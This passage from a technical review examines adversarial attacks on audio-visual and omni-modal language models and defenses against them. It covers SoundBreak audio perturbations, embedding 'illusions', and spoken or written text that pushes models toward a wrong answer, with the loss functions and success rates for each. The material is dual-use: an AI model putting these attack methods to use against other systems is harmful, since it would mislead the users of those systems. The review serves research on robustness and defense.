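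In *SoundBreak*, the attacker has the model's weights and adds the same ten-second sound to every clip, repeating it if the clip is longer. The researchers searched for a sound $\delta$ that minimized an attack loss over $N$ training clips, each with a question $q$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}\big(x_a^{(i)}+\delta,\; x_v^{(i)},\; q^{(i)}\big).$$

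They started from a recording of ringing bells and changed it in small gradient steps.

They tried six attack losses. One lowers the probability of the correct answer. Another minimizes the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the attacked sound and those of the clean sound. Three act on attention, by lowering it for video, raising it for sound or pushing it toward a random pattern. The last changes the hidden states, which are the vectors inside the language model's layers. A combined attack adds all six with equal weight.

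The table shows attack success rates in percent for perturbations trained on VideoLLaMA2 with clips from AVQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions about everyday scenes. Music-AVQA contains short-answer questions about musical performances. For AVSD, the model describes what people are doing at home, and another language model judges whether the description is correct. The last column gives the signal-to-noise ratio, adjusted so that overall volume doesn't affect it.

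| What the attack changes | AVQA | Music-AVQA | AVSD | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 10.27 | 10.74 | 50.43 | −11.48 dB |
| Sound embeddings | 89.12 | 12.92 | 57.03 | −1.77 dB |
| Attention to video | 18.72 | 7.94 | 49.34 | −1.02 dB |
| Attention to sound | 56.21 | 9.81 | 43.85 | 0.33 dB |
| Attention pattern | 17.24 | 9.81 | 45.67 | 0.05 dB |
| Hidden states | 15.13 | 10.28 | 41.53 | 0.56 dB |
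| All six | 96.03 | 13.80 | 59.48 | −6.23 dB |

The attack on the sound embeddings succeeds on 89.12% of the AVQA questions that the model had answered correctly. Its loss uses neither the questions nor the answers, so the attacker doesn't have to know what users will ask. The attack needs only the sound encoder and the projection layer.

Changes in attention explain only part of the damage. The combined attack raised the average attention score of the sound tokens from 9.01 to 29.23, while the score of the video tokens fell only from 15.50 to 13.30. That fits the example above, in which the video loses influence because the sound gains so much. But the attack on the sound embeddings raised the sound score only to 13.55 and succeeded far more often than the attack that raised it to 21.49. The content of the sound tokens evidently mattered more than the amount of attention they got.

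Some of the smaller figures are unreliable. The attack on attention to video reportedly succeeded on 18.72% of the AVQA questions, which should have lowered accuracy by at least 13 points, but the reported drop is 3.6 points. The figures for the attack on the attention pattern conflict in the same way, but those for the large effects don't.

### Worse than guessing

VideoLLaMA2 answers 95.6% of the AVQA questions correctly without an attack and 3.9% under the combined attack. *SoundBreak* doesn't give the number of options per question, but random guessing would score above 3.9% if there were 25 or fewer.

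The researchers tested no video-only model, but if the lists have no more than 25 options, even guessing without the video would have beaten the attacked model. In that case, the fused model under attack did worse than any reasonable model using only the clean stream would have, so having both streams did harm.

The low score also means that the attack did more than remove the sound, since without sound the model could still have used the video or, at worst, guessed. The added sound may have steered the model toward wrong options, or the model may have given replies that matched none of the options, which would also count as wrong. *SoundBreak* doesn't break down the wrong answers, so it isn't clear how often each happened. Low confidence wouldn't have revealed the attack, because the model's average confidence was still 0.85 when the combined attack succeeded, compared with 0.93 on the same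 questions with clean sound.

The researchers ran no control with silence or with random noise of the same loudness. The nearest substitute is their attack on the probability of the correct answer, which added the loudest sound of any of their attacks, with about 14 times the power of the original. That sound raised Whisper Large-v2's word error rate on read speech by 97 percentage points, yet VideoLLaMA2 still answered 85.0% of the AVQA questions correctly. Loudness alone therefore doesn't explain the drop to 3.9%. The 85.0% also suggests that the video is enough to answer most AVQA questions, so accuracy in a real video-only test would probably be far above chance.

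### A loud sound that works on one model

The combined attack is easy to notice, because at a signal-to-noise ratio of −6.23 dB the added sound has about 4.2 times the power of the original. *SoundBreak* reports in its abstract that success rates reach up to 96% and that attacks can succeed at low distortion, with a ratio above 0 dB, but these are different attacks. The most successful perturbation above 0 dB, which raises attention to sound, succeeds 56.21% of the time. Even at 0.33 dB, the added sound is almost as powerful as the original, and anyone listening would notice it.

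The limits on how much the attack could change each audio sample were also loose. The researchers tried limits (epsilon) from 0.3 to 1.0 on audio with values from −1 to 1. The smallest is 600 times the 0.0005 that *Push-Pull* allowed in its attack on active speaker detection, where perturbing the sound had almost no effect.

The search began with a recording of bells, which is another reason some answers counted as errors may be correct. "Bells" is a correct answer for an altered clip that contains a barking dog and much louder bells. But all the attacks started from the same recording, and several did little harm, so the bells alone can't explain the errors. Adding the original bell recording at the same volume would have shown how much the optimization contributed.

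A perturbation also works mainly on the kind of clip it was trained on. The combined attack trained on AVQA succeeds on only 13.80% of Music-AVQA questions and lowers accuracy there from 80.7% to 75.0%. When the attack on the sound embeddings is trained on Music-AVQA clips, it succeeds 89.07% of the time there but only 2.30% of the time on AVQA, so the weak transfer to Music-AVQA isn't because questions about music are hard to attack.

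The AVSD results are harder to trust. Each of the seven attacks trained on AVQA changed between 41% and 60% of the verdicts from correct to incorrect, including attacks that had little effect on AVQA itself. Some verdicts might change after any small difference in wording. Comparing descriptions of the clean clip with descriptions of the same clip with a harmless added sound would show how many.

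On the Qwen models, the researchers report success rates only for the attack on the probability of the correct answer. Each column is for perturbations computed on one model, and each row is for the model on which the researchers tested them. The diagonal therefore shows white-box attacks, and the other cells show transfer. The figures are percentages:

| Model tested | Computed on VideoLLaMA2 | Computed on Qwen 2.5 Omni | Computed on Qwen 3 Omni |
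|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | 10.27 | 1.97 | 1.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni | 4.61 | 5.10 | 3.80 |
| Qwen 3 Omni | 3.62 | 1.12 | 4.40 |

The attack's low success rates on the Qwen models, 5.10% and 4.40% for an attacker who has the weights, may come from a search that stopped too early rather than from robustness. The same attack succeeded only 10.27% of the time on VideoLLaMA2 in this test, where the researchers trained it on 2,000 clips for 300,000 steps. When they trained it on 10,000 clips, it succeeded against VideoLLaMA2 2.16% of the time after 100,000 steps, 78.82% after 200,000 and 93.15% after 500,000.

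The attack on the sound embeddings adds a little evidence that the Qwen models are harder to attack. It lowered the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed embeddings to 0.50 on VideoLLaMA2, but only to 0.74 on Qwen 2.5 Omni and 0.93 on Qwen 3 Omni. The Qwen encoders may be sturdier, or the search for a perturbation may have worked less well on them. The researchers used less precise arithmetic for the Qwen models to save memory, but kept full precision on VideoLLaMA2 to keep gradients stable.

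Other results also suggest that the searches often missed the best attack. In one experiment, the attack on the sound embeddings succeeded 73.51% of the time with a budget of 1.0, compared with 89.12% in the main table. No budget was above 1.0, so the better perturbation was also allowed in that experiment. Similarly, attacking the hidden states of only the first ten layers succeeded 32.85% of the time, more than twice as often as attacking all 28. Tailoring the sound to each clip would also give the attacker more freedom, as it would with Li and colleagues' universal perturbation.

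*SoundBreak*'s main experiments add the perturbation directly to the sound file. The version published at the ACL conference in July 2026 covers four models instead of three and simulates room echoes. It reports that the attacks remain effective with the echoes, and its top success rate is still 96%. *Attacker’s Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (Sadasivan, 2026) reports that noise played through the air can degrade the answers of language models that take sound. This makes an attack through a loudspeaker more plausible, but those models have no video that might help them resist it.

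### Encoders with one space for everything

ImageBind and AudioCLIP are pretrained encoders that place sounds, images and text in a single embedding space. A bark, a picture of a dog and the word "dog" all get similar vectors. Other software can use these vectors regardless of the type of input they came from.

This convenience also helps an attacker. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, altered a sound or an image so that its vector pointed toward a target of a different kind. With $g_a$ for the sound encoder, $g_t$ for the target's encoder and $y_t$ for the target, such as a picture or a sentence, the attack on a sound is

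$$\min_{\delta}\; 1-\cos\big(g_a(x_a+\delta),\; g_t(y_t)\big).$$

Inputs altered using projected gradient descent (PGD) fooled classifiers based on ImageBind and AudioCLIP more than 99% of the time. The same approach misled software that generates images or text from the encoders' vectors or retrieves sounds, although the attacker had not computed the perturbation for any of these tasks. These systems rely on the altered input's vector and have no clean second stream that could correct it.

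Adding a clean stream might not help much, because vectors that belong together naturally are not very close in this space. Zhang and colleagues found that an attacker can bring a sound and a target much closer together than any natural pair. Suppose a system names the event in a clip by adding the cosine similarity of the sound to each label and that of the image to each label. In this invented example, the clip shows a barking dog, and the attacker wants the answer "horse":

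| Label | Clean sound | Attacked sound | Clean image | Total, no attack | Total, sound attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Horse | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, which limits each stream's influence, but that limit is far too loose when natural scores are around 0.3. If each stream were capped at 0.30, "dog" and "horse" would tie at 0.35. This matches the earlier finding that an attacker who fully controls one of two equally influential streams can force at least a tie.

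Attacks on images also transferred well between related encoders. Perturbations that Zhang and colleagues computed on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, fooled image classification with ImageBind every time and with AudioCLIP 90% of the time. One likely reason is that ImageBind's image encoder started as a copy of CLIP's. VideoLLaMA2's visual encoder is also based on CLIP, so similar perturbations to the video alone might fool it, but this would need testing. Attacks on Titan, Amazon's commercial encoder, succeeded on 42% of images. The attacker could only submit inputs and see the resulting vectors, and started from perturbations computed on open encoders.

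Cleaning the input before it reaches the encoder can help. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt perturbed inputs with generative models, combined the results from several versions, and cut the attack's success on ImageBind to nearly zero. But a cleaning step may fail against an adaptive attack. Zhang and colleagues designed perturbations to survive JPEG compression, which normally removes them, and reached success rates of 88% and 94%.

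### A voice that names the wrong answer

An attacker can mislead an omni-modal model without access to its gradients or weights. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) added a computer-generated voice that named a wrong answer. They doubled the voice's volume and repeated the sentence throughout the clip.

The two main tests were MMA-Bench and WorldSense. In MMA-Bench, the model identifies an object from 49 classes, and each question is about either the picture or the sound. The added voice says, for instance, "This is an object of horse." WorldSense has multiple-choice questions that can require both streams, and the voice says "The answer is" followed by a wrong option. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column shows the share of WorldSense questions on which the model chose the spoken answer.

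| Model | Picture questions, clean | Picture questions, voice added | WorldSense, clean | WorldSense, voice added | Chose the spoken answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.68 | 63.83 | 48.71 | 24.10 | 60.57 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 92.88 | 86.93 | 55.72 | 24.87 | 61.39 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.25 | 96.49 | 69.27 | 37.22 | 43.41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 97.11 | 96.96 | 67.13 | 51.74 | 32.18 |

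On questions about the picture, the voice hardly affects Google's two Gemini models, but Qwen2.5-Omni loses almost 13 points, although the video still shows the right object. On WorldSense, the voice misleads every model in the table. Without it, the models choose the same wrong option between 9.53% and 17.67% of the time, so the voice causes most of their matching answers.

WorldSense may be harder because a model can't safely ignore the sound when the answer might depend on it. The wording also differs, and "The answer is" followed by one of the listed options works as a hint about the test as well as evidence about the clip. The results don't show which of these differences matters more. In both tests, the voice may also cause errors by covering useful sound, even if its words don't influence the model.

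Most of this attack's effect comes from speech that people can plainly hear. When Chen and Ghadiyaram used voices that most listeners failed to notice, Qwen2.5-Omni chose the attacker's answer on 25.1% of WorldSense questions, up from 18.3% without an attack.

The voice hardly changed how often PandaGPT, an older model, gave the attacker's answer, with the share on WorldSense rising only from 25.27% to 25.75%. Chen and Ghadiyaram attribute this to poor speech recognition rather than robustness. On the picture questions in MMA-Bench, the voice lowered PandaGPT's accuracy from 28.75% to 18.54%, though the model gave the spoken answer less than 1% of the time. A model like this may also be vulnerable to attacks that target its embeddings and don't depend on understanding words. Zhang and colleagues cite PandaGPT as an example of a language model that takes the kind of embeddings they attacked.

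Chen and Ghadiyaram also changed only the video, writing the wrong answer on the frames. On questions about the sound, Qwen2.5-Omni gave the written answer 46.17% of the time, Gemini 3.7 Flash 12.21% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 2.60%. On WorldSense, the rates were 73.22%, 56.72% and 41.01%. So altered video can override clean sound in these models too, at least when the change is readable text.

Attacking a model with readable text is very different from faintly perturbing the pixels. Researchers have studied image attacks extensively, but mostly on models that combine images with text. Of the 65 studies that Jain, Arık and Thakur tabulate, 58 involve images or video and only 9 involve sound. An attack on a model that takes no sound can't show whether clean sound would have protected it.

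The best sign that a clean stream does give an omni-modal model some protection comes from altering both streams at once. When the voice and the text named the same wrong answer, Qwen2.5-Omni was misled far more often than when only one of them did:

| MMA-Bench questions | Voice only | Text only | Both, if independent | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the picture | 24.27% | 50.34% | 62.4% | 83.13% |
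| About the sound | 34.93% | 46.17% | 65.0% | 83.43% |

The third column shows how often at least one of the two changes would mislead the model if they worked independently. For picture questions, that is $1 - (1-0.2427)(1-0.5034)$, or 62.4%. The measured rates with both changes are about 20 points higher. On many clips, the two changes misled the model only when combined. The unaltered stream had apparently kept the model from giving the attacker's answer on those clips, though the second change also added its own evidence for that answer.

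## Is sound or image the weaker stream?

Experiments that attack each stream in turn have more often found the image to be the weaker one, though *SoundBreak*'s attack on the sound alone made VideoLLaMA2 answer almost every AVQA question wrong. *SoundBreak* also gives practical reasons to worry about sound. An attacker can reach it through a compromised microphone or a loudspeaker in the room, and altered sound may be harder to detect than altered images. But easy access to the sound doesn't make a model more sensitive to it.

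### Enough to fail, or worse than the alternative

*SoundBreak* reports a 96.03% success rate on AVQA for its attack on the sound, but it reports no attack on the image. The result is evidence that perturbing the sound is enough to make a model fail, but it doesn't establish which stream is weaker. Suppose a fused model is 80% accurate on clean clips, 10% accurate when an attacker perturbs the sound, and 2% accurate when the attacker perturbs the image (invented figures). The image is this model's weaker stream, even though the attack on the sound also ruins its accuracy.

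Very strong attacks can't show which stream is weaker, because accuracy falls to near zero whichever one is attacked. Yang, Lin and colleagues' cooking model failed almost completely whichever of its three inputs they attacked. A useful comparison needs attack budgets small enough that the model still gets some answers right in both tests.

The evidence does not show that attacking the sound is usually enough to fool a model. The same perturbation mostly failed on Music-AVQA, and in *Push-Pull* an attack on the sound barely affected the active speaker detector.

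### Why equal budgets are not equal attacks

Tian and Xu used an epsilon of 0.06 for both sound and image, which probably isn't a fair comparison. Audio samples usually range from −1 to 1 and stay close to zero most of the time. If a recording's typical level is 0.1, a change of 0.06 is more than half of that level and would sound like a loud hiss. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the same change is about an eighth of a mid-gray pixel's value and would look like fairly faint grain.

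*Push-Pull* sets the video budget at 1,000 times the sound budget because the largest imperceptible changes to sound and video are numerically far apart. Much of that factor may just reflect units. If the pixels ran from 0 to 255 and the sound from −1 to 1, putting the pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 would reduce the factor to about 4.

The streams also differ in how many values an attacker can change. Tian and Xu's model took six seconds of sound at 11,025 samples per second, or 66,150 values. A color frame of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for a ResNet18, has 150,528 values.

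*Push-Pull* uses this difference to explain why its attacks on video worked better, but more inputs help the attacker only if the weights don't shrink in proportion. For example, if an engineer replaces every pixel with four identical copies and divides each weight by four, a linear model gives the same score as before. An attacker with the same epsilon can shift that score by the same amount as before, despite having four times as many pixels to change.

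### Decibels

A signal-to-noise ratio compares a perturbation with the stream it alters, so it doesn't depend on units. If the attacker moves every value by $\epsilon$ and the stream's typical (root-mean-square) value is $r$, the ratio is

$$20\log_{10}\frac{r}{\epsilon}\ \text{decibels}.$$

The ratios below assume a sound level of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1 and a typical brightness of half the maximum. They also assume that pixels run from 0 to 1 in Tian and Xu's experiment and from 0 to 255 in *Push-Pull*.

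| Study | Stream | Epsilon | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and Xu | Sound | 0.06 | 4 dB |
| Tian and Xu | Image | 0.06 | 18 dB |
| *Push-Pull* | Sound | 0.0005 | 46 dB |
| *Push-Pull* | Video | 0.5 | 48 dB |

On this scale, the two *Push-Pull* budgets are nearly equal, yet the attack on the video did far more damage.

Tian and Xu's sound perturbation was about 14 dB stronger than their image perturbation, but the image attack still did more damage. This is strong evidence against sound generally being the weaker stream. The sound perturbation would be the weaker of the two only if the assumptions behind this comparison were badly wrong. Even if the recording were three times as loud, its signal-to-perturbation ratio would be only 14 dB. If Tian and Xu rescaled their pixels in the usual way for a ResNet18, the image perturbation was even weaker.

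Decibels don't measure how noticeable a perturbation is, however. Qin and colleagues hid perturbations beneath louder sounds at nearby frequencies, but noise of the same power would be obvious in a silent pause. For images, the decibel formula counts overall brightness as signal, although people mostly notice contrast.

*SoundBreak* adds a second measure, LPIPS, which uses a neural network to compare two pictures, in this case spectrograms of the clean and attacked sound. The attack on the sound embeddings scored 0.08, which the researchers describe as relatively small perceptual distortion. But its signal-to-noise ratio was −1.77 dB, so the added sound had about 1.5 times the power of the original. LPIPS was developed for photographs, and spectrograms that differ only slightly can sound very different to a listener.

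### What people notice, and what breaks a simpler model

A more direct method would be to adjust both perturbations until people detected them equally often. The *Push-Pull* listening and viewing test doesn't do this, because the attacked clips had changes in both streams. The test also had only 60 choices in total, so the true rate of correct answers could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 66%. Even if nobody can detect either perturbation, one may be just below the limit of perception and the other far below it, so a researcher would have to raise each budget until people began to notice.

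One can also compare how much each perturbation damages a model that uses only that stream. On Kinetics-Sounds, Tian and Xu's sound-only model lost 95% of its accuracy under FGSM, and their image-only model lost 72%. By this measure, too, the sound perturbation was stronger, although the fused model lost more accuracy under the image attack.

If a sound encoder is unusually fragile, matching budgets in this way would hide that, because the researcher would compensate by giving the sound attack a smaller budget. The result also depends on the choice of single-stream model. Two of *SoundBreak*'s perturbations succeeded almost equally often against the speech recognizer Whisper (98.20% and 97.38%). Against VideoLLaMA2 on AVQA, one of them succeeded nearly nine times as often as the other.

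### Hiding part of a clip

Zhang, Liang and colleagues compared the streams by randomly masking up to 30% of a clip's duration instead of adding noise. Using duration let them mask the same share of either stream. Their model, trained on Kinetics-Sounds, added the sound and video features together. Masking the video reduced accuracy more than masking the same share of the sound, by a margin of 12.3%. They concluded that the model relied heavily on video.

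Masking both streams at the same moments did somewhat more harm than masking them at different moments, presumably because one stream could no longer fill the gap in the other. The model tolerated short gaps fairly well, with accuracy of at least 50% when less than 20% of the clip was hidden.

This result comes from one model, and the paper is inconsistent about its design. In the description of the masking test, VGG, a large image network, processes the video and the smaller AlexNet processes the sound, but in a later section the roles are reversed. A stronger video encoder could explain why the model relied on video, but it isn't clear that the model had one.

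Neither test shows whether the video was also the easier stream to attack, because masking is not an attack and the paper's attacks perturb both streams. One of the paper's transfer experiments is consistent with greater reliance on video. FGSM perturbations computed on one model fooled seven others 31.7% of the time on average. Computing the gradients from several randomly masked copies of each clip improved this by up to 3.8% when only the sound was masked, 9.3% when only the video was masked and 13.8% when both were.

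### Measuring weakness inside the model

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, perturb the features that represent each stream inside the model instead of the raw sound or pixels. Let $x_m$ be the features of stream $m$. The budget is a fixed share $\lambda$ of their overall size:

$$\|\delta_m\|_F \le \lambda\|x_m\|_F .$$

The Frobenius norm, marked $F$, is the L2 norm applied to a table of numbers. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, the perturbation is a fifth the size of the features in every stream, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 14 dB.

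The attacker does the most damage in a single small step by moving the features along the gradient of the loss. The loss then rises by approximately

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_m \approx \lambda\,\|\nabla_{x_m}\mathcal{L}\|_F\,\|x_m\|_F .$$

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues measure a stream's vulnerability as the product of the two norms, without $\lambda$. In an invented example, sound with a gradient of size 0.02 and features of size 50 has a vulnerability of 1, while video with a gradient of size 0.05 and features of size 40 has a vulnerability of 2. The same relative change would then raise the loss twice as much when made to the video as when made to the sound.

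This avoids a problem with Yang, Wei and colleagues' vulnerability indicator, which changes with the units of the input. If an engineer makes the features ten times larger and adjusts the next layer to match, the gradient becomes ten times smaller, so the product of the features and the gradient stays the same.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that video was the most vulnerable stream on CMU-MOSEI, a dataset for recognizing sentiment from sound, video and text. The study's other two datasets are UR-FUNNY, which has the same three streams and is used for recognizing humor, and AVMNIST, which combines sound with still images.

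They also used the measure to direct more of the attack toward the vulnerable streams. On an undefended CMU-MOSEI model, with $\lambda$ at 0.2, this lowered accuracy under PGD only from 22.87% to 21.69%. The effect was larger on some adversarially trained models, one of which fell from 61.73% to 53.63% with $\lambda$ at 0.5. Knowing which stream is weaker can therefore help an attacker.

The measure leaves out the encoder, which is a serious omission when comparing sound with images. A stream whose features tolerate large changes may still be easy to attack if its encoder turns a faint noise into a large change. Encoders seem to differ greatly in how much they amplify noise, since *SoundBreak*'s attack on the sound embeddings changed those embeddings much more on VideoLLaMA2 than on the Qwen models.

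### Does the task decide?

The available results point in different directions, and only two of the four tasks below have a direct comparison:

| Task | Source | Main figure | Weaker stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event classification | Tian and Xu | On Kinetics-Sounds, attacking the image costs 10 points more accuracy than attacking the sound | Image |
| Speech recognition | Ma, Petridis and Pantic | Cutting the sound budget to a quarter restores 22 points of accuracy | Probably sound |
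| Active speaker detection | *Push-Pull* | Attacking the video costs 22 points more precision than attacking the sound | Video |
| Question answering | *SoundBreak* | Attacking the sound succeeds 96% of the time | Unknown |

The speech result is indirect evidence of which stream is weaker, because it comes from attacks on both streams at once. For question answering, Chen and Ghadiyaram changed each stream separately. On WorldSense, written answers misled three models more often than spoken ones, but neither change was a small perturbation.

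The task can't be the whole explanation, because studies of event classification on Kinetics-Sounds disagree. Tian and Xu's model was more vulnerable to attacks on the image, and Li and colleagues' model was far more vulnerable to attacks on the video. But attacks on the sound did more damage to Yang, Wei and colleagues' model, whether they used ordinary training or any of three methods meant to make it more robust.

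Which stream a model relies on is a better predictor of which one is weaker. Yang, Wei and colleagues' ordinary model lost more accuracy without the sound than without the images, and it was also more vulnerable to attacks on the sound. In Tian and Xu's tests, the image was much more informative than the sound, and attacking the image did more damage. Li and colleagues' result adds less support than it seems to, because they used the attacks themselves to infer that their model relied on video.

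Reliance doesn't fully explain which stream is weaker, because the method of fusion can also change which attack does more damage, even when the budgets stay the same. Tian and Xu tested five ways of combining features with the same kinds of encoder, the same clips and the same budgets. The image was the weaker stream with two of them, but attacks on the sound did more damage with the sum, FiLM and the gated sum. The difference was 10 or 11 of the 104 test videos in each of these three cases, and the sound perturbation was probably much stronger, so the results are weak evidence that sound was the weaker stream.

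Training may also change which stream is weaker. In *Push-Pull*, a PGD attack on both streams changed the ordinary detector's video embeddings by 32% of their length and its sound embeddings by 17%. After adversarial training with PGD, the order reversed on the same task and with the same budgets, with video embeddings changing by 19% and sound embeddings by 28%. *Push-Pull* measured these changes after cross-attention had mixed information between the streams, so each change can't be attributed to one input.

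Unequal budgets could also explain part of Yang, Wei and colleagues' result. They limited the L2 size of each perturbation, but the same L2 size can be stronger relative to one input than another. For a color image of 224 by 224 pixels with a typical brightness of 0.5, an L2 budget of 1.0 gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 46 dB. For ten seconds of waveform at 16,000 samples per second with a typical level of 0.1, it gives about 32 dB, a much stronger perturbation. The ratio for a spectrogram would depend on its scale.

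A researcher could test whether reliance determines which stream is weaker by training the same network twice, once to rely on sound and once to rely on video, and attacking both versions over a range of matched signal-to-noise ratios. The weaker stream should switch between the two versions if reliance is the cause, and stay the same if the cause is the encoder or the budget.

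## Which defenses work, and what do they cost?

An attacker can choose whichever stream is weaker, so a defense has to protect both. Researchers have published several defenses for fused models. All of them raise accuracy under some attacks, usually with little loss on clean clips, but none reliably makes an attacked fused model as accurate as one that uses only the clean stream.

Some defenses may also seem more robust than they are because the attack used to test them wasn't adaptive or had no useful gradients to follow.

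### Separating the features and rebuilding them

Tian and Xu designed a defense with two parts for their event classifier. The first part changes the training. They add the cosine similarity between the sound features $f_a$ and the image features $f_v$ to the usual classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \frac{f_a\cdot f_v}{\lVert f_a\rVert_2\,\lVert f_v\rVert_2}.$$

Training lowers this sum, so it makes the two lists of features less alike. Both encoders end in rectified linear units, so the similarity can't fall below 0. It reaches 0 only when no position in the lists is active for both streams.

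Tian and Xu argue that giving each stream its own part of the feature space makes a model more robust because clips of the same event then cluster more tightly within each stream, so an attacker has to push a clip further to reach another event's cluster. Their feature plots show tighter clusters, especially for images. They also tried the more intuitive approach of making sound and image features agree, as *Push-Pull*'s loss does for active speaker detection, but this barely helped against single-stream attacks.

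The second part is a memory bank, a matrix $M_a$ whose columns are the sound features of clean training clips. The model tries to rebuild the features of each new clip from a few of these columns. It looks for weights $\alpha$ that minimize

$$\lVert f_a - M_a\alpha\rVert_2^2 + 0.1\,\lVert\alpha\rVert_1 .$$

The first term keeps the rebuilt features $M_a\alpha$ close to the ones the encoder produced. The second penalizes the total size of the weights, which keeps most of them at zero. A separate bank does the same for images.

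The bank can remove changes that resemble nothing in the clean clips. It is less useful if the attacker has made a cello's features look like a guitar's, because the bank also contains guitar features. Tian and Xu got better results when they averaged the rebuilt features with the original ones, but this averaging leaves half of the attacker's shift in place even if the reconstruction is perfect.

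These are the accuracies on MIT-MUSIC, in percent, under FGSM with an epsilon of 0.06:

| Model | No attack | Sound attacked | Image attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 88.46 | 51.92 | 45.19 | 15.38 |
| Similar features | 89.42 | 52.88 | 45.19 | 31.73 |
| Dissimilar features | 91.35 | 70.19 | 46.15 | 36.54 |
| Memory bank | 89.42 | 53.85 | 50.00 | 20.19 |
| Dissimilar features and memory bank | 90.38 | 73.08 | 53.85 | 42.31 |
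| Clean stream alone | – | 81.73 | 59.62 | – |

With the full defense, the model recognizes 22 more of the 104 test videos when the sound is attacked and 9 more when the image is attacked. Most of the first gain comes from the dissimilar features. But under a sound attack, the defended model still recognizes 9 fewer videos than the image-only model (73.08% vs. 81.73%), and under an image attack, it recognizes 6 fewer than the sound-only model does with clean sound.

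Differences of 6 or 9 videos could be due to chance. The results for MIM, the stronger attack, are clearer:

| Collection | Sound attacked: no defense | Sound attacked: defended | Image alone | Image attacked: no defense | Image attacked: defended | Sound alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-MUSIC | 20.19 | 64.42 | 81.73 | 16.35 | 27.88 | 59.62 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | 11.18 | 44.72 | 66.08 | 9.63 | 16.04 | 35.99 |
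| AVE | 15.17 | 52.99 | 65.17 | 10.20 | 14.43 | 29.85 |

The defense recovers much of the accuracy lost to attacks on the sound but little of that lost to attacks on the image. In every case, the model would do better without the attacked stream.

The defense has little effect on clean accuracy, which rises by 1.9 points on MIT-MUSIC and 1.0 on AVE, and falls by 1.1 on Kinetics-Sounds. But the model has to solve the minimization twice for every clip it classifies.

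Tian and Xu solved the reconstruction problem with a differentiable method, so an attacker could compute gradients through it. They don't say whether their own attacks did. The gradients they used evidently helped somewhat, since replacing FGSM with MIM lowered the defended model's accuracy on MIT-MUSIC from 53.85% to 27.88% when the image was attacked. An adaptive attacker could go further and steer the features toward the bank's clips of a chosen wrong event.

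### When ignoring a stream looks like robustness

Tian and Xu also tested an existing defense for image classifiers, the prototype conformity loss (PCL), which pulls the features of each class toward a common center and pushes the centers apart. On Kinetics-Sounds, the model with PCL resisted attacks on the sound because it had learned to make almost no use of sound. It was 64.50% accurate on clean clips and 63.43% accurate when FGSM perturbed the sound. An image-only model was more accurate on the clean clips, at 66.08%.

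Averaging a model's accuracy over several attacks hides this shortcut, and can even reward it. Tian and Xu therefore propose a score called relative improvement. With $C$ for clean accuracy and $A$ for the average accuracy under attacks on the sound, the image and both, it is

$$\text{RI} = (C_{\text{defended}} + A_{\text{defended}}) - (C_{\text{undefended}} + A_{\text{undefended}}).$$

On MIT-MUSIC, the paper's own defense raises clean accuracy from 88.46% to 90.38% and average accuracy under attack from 37.50% to 56.41%. Its score is the sum of these two changes, 20.83. On Kinetics-Sounds, PCL raises the average under attack by 16.85 points but lowers clean accuracy by 7.92 points, for a score of 8.93.

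However, the penalty is too light. On Kinetics-Sounds, an image-only model still has a positive score, 4.55 under FGSM and 12.49 under MIM. PCL also beats Tian and Xu's own defense on that dataset under MIM, scoring 19.44 against 15.45. Tian and Xu acknowledge that biased models deserve a heavier penalty.

A simpler check is whether the defended model beats both single-stream models on clean clips. PCL fails this check on Kinetics-Sounds. Tian and Xu's defense passes with 71.33%, so its model must still use the sound.

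### Leaving out the odd stream

Yang, Lin and colleagues trained a model to find the attacked stream and leave it out. Like the lip-sync detector, their method checks for disagreement between streams, but it uses the result to change the answer instead of flagging the clip.

For a model with $k$ streams, they add an "odd-one-out" network that compares the features of all streams and outputs $k+1$ probabilities. The first $k$ are the probabilities that each stream is the perturbed one, and the last is the probability that all of them are clean. The model also has $k+1$ small fusion networks. Each of the first $k$ leaves out one stream, and the last uses them all. If $o_i$ is the $i$-th probability and $e_i$ the output of the matching fusion network, the combined features are

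$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o_i\,e_i .$$

If the sound is under attack and the odd-one-out network assigns a 90% probability to that, 90% of the weight goes to the fusion network that leaves out the sound. The other 10% goes to networks that mostly still include it, so the method reduces the attacked stream's influence but sets no hard limit on it.

During training, Yang, Lin and colleagues perturb one stream at a time using PGD on the defended model. They train the odd-one-out network to identify the perturbed stream and the fusion networks to produce the correct answer despite the perturbation, while leaving the encoders unchanged.

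Yang, Lin and colleagues tested this on the EPIC-Kitchens cooking videos. The table shows the percentage of actions for which each model named the correct verb. The second and third models were also trained on attacked clips, but had no odd-one-out network. The last row shows models trained on only the two clean streams.

| Model | No attack | Frames attacked | Motion attacked | Sound attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
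| Ordinary concatenation | 59.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Concatenation trained on attacks | 61.2 | 22.3 | 25.4 | 20.4 |
| Gated fusion trained on attacks | 60.9 | 26.0 | 35.9 | 21.3 |
| Odd-one-out | 61.5 | 48.0 | 48.5 | 46.5 |
| Two clean streams | – | 55.8 | 50.0 | 53.9 |

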